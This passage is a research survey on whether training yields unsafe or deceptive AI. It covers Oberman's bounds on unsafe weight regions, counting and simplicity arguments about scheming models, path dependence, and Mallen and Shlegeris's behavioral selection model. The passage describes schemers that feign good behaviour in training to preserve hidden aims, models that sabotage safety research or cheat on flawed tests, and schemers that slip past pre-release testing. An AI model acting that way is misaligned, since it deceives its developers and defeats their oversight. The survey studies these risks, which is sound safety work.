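Many failure regions would not have a small volume. Suppose a model is unsafe whenever one particular weight exceeds 4, whatever the others are. This region has infinite volume, and its stationary probability is about 0.00003 however many weights the model has. In a real network, too, many changes to the weights probably don't affect unsafe behaviour.

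A second bound uses the loss gap instead of the volume. It becomes informative when

g > (h_max/h_min) × dT/2

For a quadratic loss, dT/2 is the average amount by which noise raises the loss above the minimum. If noise adds 0.1 to the loss and the steepest direction has 100 times the curvature of the flattest, unsafe weights must have a loss more than 10 above the minimum. In a language model with a minimum loss of 2 nats per token, unsafe weights would have to predict text worse than guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens.

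### Passing through a failure region

A small stationary probability doesn't guarantee that the weights avoid the failure region on the way. Oberman's simplest example has a single weight with loss w²/2 and temperature 1, so the stationary distribution is the standard normal distribution. Training starts at w = 10, and the failure region runs from 4 to 6. At time t, the weight has a normal distribution with

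mean 10e^(−t) and variance 1 − e^(−2t)

The weight starts outside the failure region, and its long-run (stationary) probability of being inside is about 0.00003. But at time log 2, or about 0.69, its mean is 5 and its variance is 0.75, so the probability is about 0.75, which is about 24,000 times the stationary value. Oberman's rounded figures give a factor of about 100,000. By time 2 the probability has fallen to about 0.004, still about 120 times the stationary value.

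With a learning rate of 0.01, time log 2 is about 69 steps. A developer who stopped training then would probably have an unsafe model, even though the stationary distribution assigns almost no probability to unsafe models.

For the general case, Oberman proves that

pₜ(F) ≤ p∞(F) + √(χ₀² p∞(F)) e^(−h_min t)

The chi-squared divergence χ₀² measures how far the starting distribution is from the stationary one. The bound comes from writing the difference between pₜ(F) and p∞(F) as a covariance under the stationary distribution. One variable is the ratio of the density at time t to the stationary density, and the other is 1 inside F and 0 outside. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations. The ratio's standard deviation starts at √χ₀² and shrinks at least as fast as e^(−h_min t), and the other variable's is at most √p∞(F).

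After the burn-in time

t* = log(χ₀²/p∞(F)) / (2h_min)

the probability is at most twice its stationary value. Rare failure regions have a longer burn-in, because the second term of the bound falls only with the square root of p∞(F).

In the example with one weight, the weight starts at an exact value, so χ₀² is infinite and the theorem applies only after noise has spread out the weight's distribution. The actual probability falls to twice its stationary value at about time 4.1. Even if we apply the theorem from the most favourable moment, it guarantees this only from about time 7.5.

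In large networks the burn-in can be far longer than any training run. If p∞(F) falls as e^(−Ad/2), it adds Ad/(4h_min) to the burn-in time, which is 250,000/h_min for a million weights and A = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a smallest curvature of 0.0005, which weight decay alone could produce, this is 5 billion steps.

The bound also covers training in discrete steps, but finite steps leave an error that more training doesn't remove. If the remaining distance from the stationary distribution is ε, measured as the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the probability of unsafe weights is at most p∞(F) + ε√p∞(F). For ε = 0.01 and p∞(F) = 10⁻¹², this is about 10⁻⁸, or 10,000 times the stationary probability.

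### How the shape of the region matters

The burn-in time uses the slowest rate at which any effect of the starting point fades. Oberman defines a local relaxation rate for each failure region, which is the rate at which that region's probability is guaranteed to settle. This local rate is never slower than the general one, so using it in place of h_min can shorten the burn-in.

In a round bowl with curvature h, the slowest trace of the starting distribution to fade is a shift of the whole cloud of weights to one side. If the failure region is a ball centred on the minimum, small equal shifts in opposite directions change its probability by the same amount. The slowest trace therefore has no effect on the region's probability, and the local rate is 2h. For a ball far from the centre, the local rate is still h, but the slow part is so small that the probability settles at rate 2h for a long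 time. For a slice of the shell where most of the probability lies, the rate is h, no faster than for the cloud as a whole. The weights can drift along the shell into the slice without climbing any barrier.

In these cases the gain is at most a factor of two, so the burn-in still grows with the number of weights. Oberman gives another limit that needs no burn-in. If the starting density is nowhere more than M times the stationary density, the probability of being in F never exceeds M p∞(F). This limit is strong when the start is close to equilibrium, but M can be huge in many dimensions. For example, if the stationary distribution is a standard normal in 1,000 dimensions and the starting distribution is a normal with the same centre and 90 per cent of the width, M is about 10⁴⁶. Fine-tuning starts from one exact setting of the weights, so M is infinite.

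Oberman's model also shows when C_bad can be small. If the bowl is perfectly round and the initial weights are spread evenly around the minimum, the cloud stays round. The dangerous fraction at each level of loss then never changes, so C_bad is 1. The probability of the failure region can still grow greatly as the cloud moves into the loss band that contains it, but it can't exceed the dangerous fraction of that band.

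An uneven bowl can give a very different result. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, half with curvature 1 and half with curvature 4, the temperature is 1, and the initial weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the band with a loss of 500, which is typical after training, the squared distance from the minimum averages 625, but it reaches 1,000 at points displaced only in the flatter directions, those with curvature 1. The initial density falls as exp(−distance²/2), while the stationary density is the same throughout the band. Training therefore raises a tiny region's share of the band's probability near those points by a factor of at least e^((1,000 − 625)/2), or about 10⁸¹.

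Nothing in this example rewards the weights for entering that region. The increase comes only from the shape of the loss and the choice of initial weights, which consequence-invariance does not control. So C_bad need not be small even when training does not reward harm, though the region's final probability may still be negligible if the region is small enough.

### Unsafe weights must cost loss

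Oberman states three main limits of the model: the noise is equally strong in every direction, there is only one basin, and unsafe weights have a visibly higher loss. The intermediate bounds can still hold when the loss has some bumps, because they need only a positive spectral gap. But the guaranteed rate can then fall exponentially with the height of the bumps divided by the temperature, as it does for the barriers in the third section.

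The condition on loss is harder to relax. If unsafe behaviour appears only on inputs absent from the training data, safe and unsafe weights can have exactly the same loss. The gap g is then zero, so there is no energy barrier, and unsafe weights can be rare only if the unsafe region has a small volume.

Bengio and colleagues try to penalise unsafe answers heavily by requiring that safety questions have a minimum weight in the training loss. This helps if a dangerous Predictor is wrong about many of those questions. But suppose safety questions have 1 per cent of the weight, and a Predictor gives dangerous answers to one in a million of them, each adding 5 nats to the loss on that question. Its total loss rises by 0.00000005 nats. That would usually leave it in the same loss band as a safe Predictor, so the bound would again depend on how rare dangerous Predictors are within the band.

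## Can these arguments say how likely training is to produce a deceptive model?

These arguments can't give even a rough probability. The probability depends on how the volume of weight space divides between deceptive and honest models, and nobody appears to have measured that for a realistic network.

In this debate, a deceptive model is one that has some other aim and behaves well in training so that training will leave that aim intact and the model can act on it later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such models schemers. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes this kind of deception from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that repeats a common programming bug when it could write the correct code is dishonest in a sense, but it has no further purpose in doing so.

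If deceptive and honest models reach the same training loss, the loss cancels and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Those odds are the ratio of the volumes of weight space that the two kinds of model occupy, weighted by the prior. More examples on which the two kinds behave alike would leave the odds unchanged. Oberman's bound doesn't help either, because it relies mainly on unsafe weights having a higher loss.

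Under an exact posterior, the losses can be treated as equal only if they are almost identical. Over a trillion tokens, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token changes the odds by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Ordinary training is unlikely to be that sensitive, so assuming equal loss is more reasonable for real networks than for the ideal posterior.

### Counting aims

Hubinger illustrates the counting argument with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what it says and do that, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell. There is only one Jesus and a few possible Luthers, but a Pascal could care about anything at all. Similarly, a model could have any of countless long-term aims and still behave well in training to protect that aim.

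*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes and criticises Carlsmith's two versions of the counting argument. The strict version is that more schemers than non-schemers would get high reward, so we should expect training to select a schemer, other things being equal. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing but admits it is "not especially principled".

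Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 training examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers on nearly every other sum. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would have had no realistic chance of learning to add, yet it generalised to new sums.

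Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and others, who trained networks to fail on held-out data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent.

### Functions, programs and weights

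Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

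For a Bayesian posterior over weights, the prior determines what to count, which is settings of the weights. A function or an aim matters only through the volume of weights that produce it. Counting programs of a fixed length roughly illustrates the difference this makes. A function that needs fewer bits leaves more bits free to take any value, so more programs compute it.

In the addition example, a table of 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, at about 14.3 bits each. If a general rule for adding takes 1,000 bits, about 2^13,200 times as many programs implement the rule as implement the table. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, whereas counting functions predicts that it won't. Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting refutes the argument from counting functions, but not one from counting programs or weights.

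Steven Byrnes argues in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, because a short specification leaves more bits free. A program that uses whatever happens to be in its memory as its goal is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and almost every goal it could end up with this way would be wrong.

Another commenter objects that once simplicity determines the weights, the number of wrong aims no longer supports the conclusion by itself. The commenter cites an agent that learned to move right in a video game because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in only a couple of per cent of training levels fixed this. Many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Byrnes replies that such a simple agent can't reason about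 its own training, so the example doesn't test whether a more capable model would deceive.

### How many bits would an honest aim cost?

A simple model of programs shows what the corrected count depends on. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended aim, and k the number of extra bits a deceptive program needs for things an honest one can do without, such as working out when good behaviour will pay off. If any long-term aim will do, the deceptive program can leave its aim to chance at no cost. Each required bit halves the number of programs, so

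odds of deceptive to honest = 2^(g − k)

Hubinger in effect sets k to zero. In his simplified picture, a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and an objective, and only the objective differs between honest and deceptive models. As the training goal gets more complicated, the honest objective gets longer while the shortest deceptive objective stays the same length, so deception should eventually have the advantage.

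Carlsmith argues that g may be very small. A deceptive model also needs a concept of honesty to appear honest, so the honest model needs extra parameters only to use that concept as its aim. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out an average one. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith also points out that k may not be zero, because reasoning about training and about when to defect could need extra parameters.

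Fifty parameters are a negligible share of such a model's capacity, so freeing them for other uses would hardly reduce the loss. But in the program count, 50 bits correspond to a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With g = 50 and k = 10, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of deception. With k = 100, they are about 10¹⁵ to one in favour of honesty. Nobody has estimated k closely enough to tell which case applies.

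Byrnes replies that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes the model can plan and deceive, so those abilities shouldn't count against deception. This makes k smaller, but not zero. A model may be able to plan over many years without having an aim that extends that far, or without using the ability whenever it answers a training question.

The formula also assumes that a network stores its aim separately from the rest of its machinery, so that one aim could replace another. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a "goal slot", because a network that specialises in its task wastes less capacity than one that could pursue any goal. They prefer to treat a goal as a description of behaviour that comes from many context-dependent habits.

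They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not determine what a system does overall. In their example, a hospital planner generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. If it generates more plans, it might pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre without operating, but it need not come up with a scheme to stop all future lawsuits. This weakens the assumption that any internal objective would lead to deception, but it doesn't rule out an AI with a coherent long-term aim.

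### Simplicity and speed

The word "simple" has several meanings in these arguments. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write out a network's algorithm, and that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network itself uses. Some writers use "simpler" to mean only "more probable beforehand", and in that sense the claim that training favours simple models adds no information. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that small networks with random weights are more likely to compute functions with short descriptions, but they didn't test whether a network takes up more volume in parameter space when its aim has a short description.

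Taken to its limit, the simplicity argument assumes that training selects strongly for the simplest aim and that the path training takes doesn't matter. A model trained only to collect gold coins might then end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term aim. Carlsmith is sceptical of this odd prediction. If aims related to the training task are easier for a network to adopt, the intended aim should be easier to adopt too.

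Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning harder. Networks also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue that it could get away with it. Neither point is decisive, because a language model can spread a chain of reasoning over many written steps, and honest models also have to respond sharply to small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

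A bias towards fast computation favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to work out why good behaviour serves its aim before it behaves well. Hubinger doubts that training could favour speed strongly enough without making models worse. He cites a machine translation experiment in which the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test loss. That experiment varied model size, which affects how much a model can store as well as how much it can compute, so it is only indirect evidence about speed.

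### When the path matters

Comparing volumes is useful only if the effects of early training wear off. Hubinger calls training highly path-dependent if similar runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned along the way. With low path dependence, similar runs reach essentially the same solution. A stationary distribution requires low path dependence in one respect, because the odds of each outcome can't depend on where a run started, but individual runs can still end in different places.

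Large differences between training runs don't establish high path dependence, because independent draws from a single stationary distribution could differ just as much. This applies to the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, which Hubinger cites as a sign of high path dependence because the runs generalised so differently. Testing for path dependence means starting groups of runs in different ways and checking whether the groups end with different distributions, as Li, Lyu and Arora did with their three training schedules.

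Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and Bayesian sampling reach common functions about equally often as evidence for low path dependence. The finding comes from small classifiers, so it provides little evidence about a large language model that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn.

If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things matters more than volume. Hubinger describes a model that first learns rough proxies for the intended aim, such as a detector for gold coins, and later understands its own training. The model could become honest by perfecting its proxies before then. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each correction to a nearly perfect proxy improves performance less than the one before.

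Alternatively, training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's understanding of what its developers want. The pointer could easily be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and correcting it might take many steps. Hubinger argues that turning the existing proxies into long-term aims is a shorter route. The model would then use everything it knew about training to perform well. Its particular aim would no longer affect the loss, so gradient descent would not push it towards a different one.

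This account depends on how much each small change improves performance, which Hubinger does not measure. Extending an aim slightly into the future might bring no improvement until the model also plans to protect that aim, in which case gradient descent would have no slope to follow. A stationary distribution can't resolve this, because it doesn't show the order in which changes occur.

Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence and guesses that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low, but he says it is unclear by how much. If honest models have a disadvantage of 10 bits, about one run in 1,000 would produce an honest model, and a developer with a reliable test could in principle keep retraining until one appeared. At 10,000 bits, the odds against honesty are about 10^3,010 to one. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously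 start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but neither their estimate nor Hubinger's bit counts come from measuring weight space.

### A dangerous solution with a higher loss

The posterior might also favour a dangerous model that fits the data slightly worse than a safe one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies Watanabe's free energy formula to a hypothetical case with a complex, aligned solution that has the lowest possible loss and a simpler, misaligned one that has a higher loss. As with the accurate and simple solutions compared earlier, the posterior favours the simpler one until there are enough training examples.

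Developers could therefore specify exactly the behaviour they want and still get a simplified version of it, such as a rule of thumb that agrees with thousands of pages of instructions except in rare cases. If the rule of thumb's errors in those cases add only 0.000001 to the average loss, and its local learning coefficient is 1,000 lower than that of the exact solution, the posterior favours the rule of thumb until there are about 24 billion examples.

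If the two solutions had the same minimum loss, as they would if one were a perfectly deceptive model, more data would only strengthen the preference for the one with the lower coefficient. The formula doesn't determine which one that is.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers as evidence that SGD can behave like the posterior. These transformers first approached ridge regression and later memorised their training tasks, and neither solution was dangerous. Extending the result to a real language model would require an aligned and a misaligned solution to the same training problem, accurate measurements of both losses and both coefficients, and evidence that training follows the predicted preference. In the example above, an error of 0.000001 in the loss gap could hide the gap completely or double it, and doubling it would roughly halve the number of examples at which the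 preference switches.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that compressing a finished model could make it less aligned. Developers often remove or round off weights so that a model can run on a phone, at a small loss of accuracy. If the rarely used parts of an aligned solution take the most memory to store, compression might remove them first.

### Selection by behaviour

More recently, researchers have asked which aims training would reward, without assuming a distribution over weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To judge how strongly training favours a pattern, Mallen and Shlegeris work out what actions it would cause and whether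 those actions would increase the pattern's influence on the deployed model.

Three kinds of motivation do equally well in their basic model:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants influence as a means to some long-term aim.
- A kludge combines many narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all behave the same way in training, so their training behaviour cancels out when we compare them, as in the posterior odds. The outcome therefore depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. They expect simplicity to favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, counting to favour schemers over fitness-seekers, and speed to favour kludges most and schemers least. They do not put numbers on these effects, so we can't use their model to work out which kind is most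 likely.

The assumption of equal reward can fail in either direction. A schemer might lose reward by deliberately doing poor work on safety research, or by revealing itself when it mistakes a test for a real chance to act. A model with the intended motivation also loses reward if the reward is flawed. For example, a coding model that follows its instructions will fail an incorrect test that a less scrupulous model would pass by cheating. The data then favour the wrong model, whatever the volumes are.

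Developers also select among models by testing them before release, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to pass such tests more often than reward-seekers, because schemers want to be deployed. Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 900 acceptable models, 90 reward-seekers and 10 schemers, and the tests reject 90 per cent of the reward-seekers but only 10 per cent of the schemers. Nine of each remain. Unacceptable models fall from 10 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent, but the proportion of them that are schemers rises from a tenth to half.

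Mallen and Shlegeris say their model would not be very helpful if training were strongly path-dependent. For example, an AI punished early on for one form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on what AI systems want. It also predicts that motivations will change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate with one another. An estimate of the probability of deception that was accurate at the end of training could therefore become outdated.

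### What a measurement would need

The closest measurement to the missing ratio is Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two image classifiers, in which the poisoned network ended with less volume around it than the normal one. But the poisoned network's errors were visible on held-out images, and it had no hidden aim. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, but they have not tested it for that.

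Repeating the comparison with a deliberately deceptive language model would not settle the counting argument, because the method measures the volume around one model at a time and the argument concerns the total over all deceptive models. If the region around each deceptive model had 2⁻³⁰ times the volume of the honest region, but there were 2⁵⁰ such regions, deceptive models would together have about a million times the volume of honest ones. Measuring one deceptive model could therefore wrongly suggest that honest models take up more volume.

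The estimates would also have to be far more accurate. The exponent in Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a small language model was about 360 million. An error of one part in a million in that exponent changes the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰, which is much larger than the 50 bits (a factor of about 10¹⁵) at stake in Carlsmith's estimate.

Even an exact ratio of volumes would not be the probability that training produces a deceptive model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly cancel the advantage of functions with a large volume, and developers train most large models with such optimisers. To get the probability, we would also have to measure how much more or less often training reaches deceptive weights than their volume implies. This is the same kind of unknown as C_bad in the previous section.
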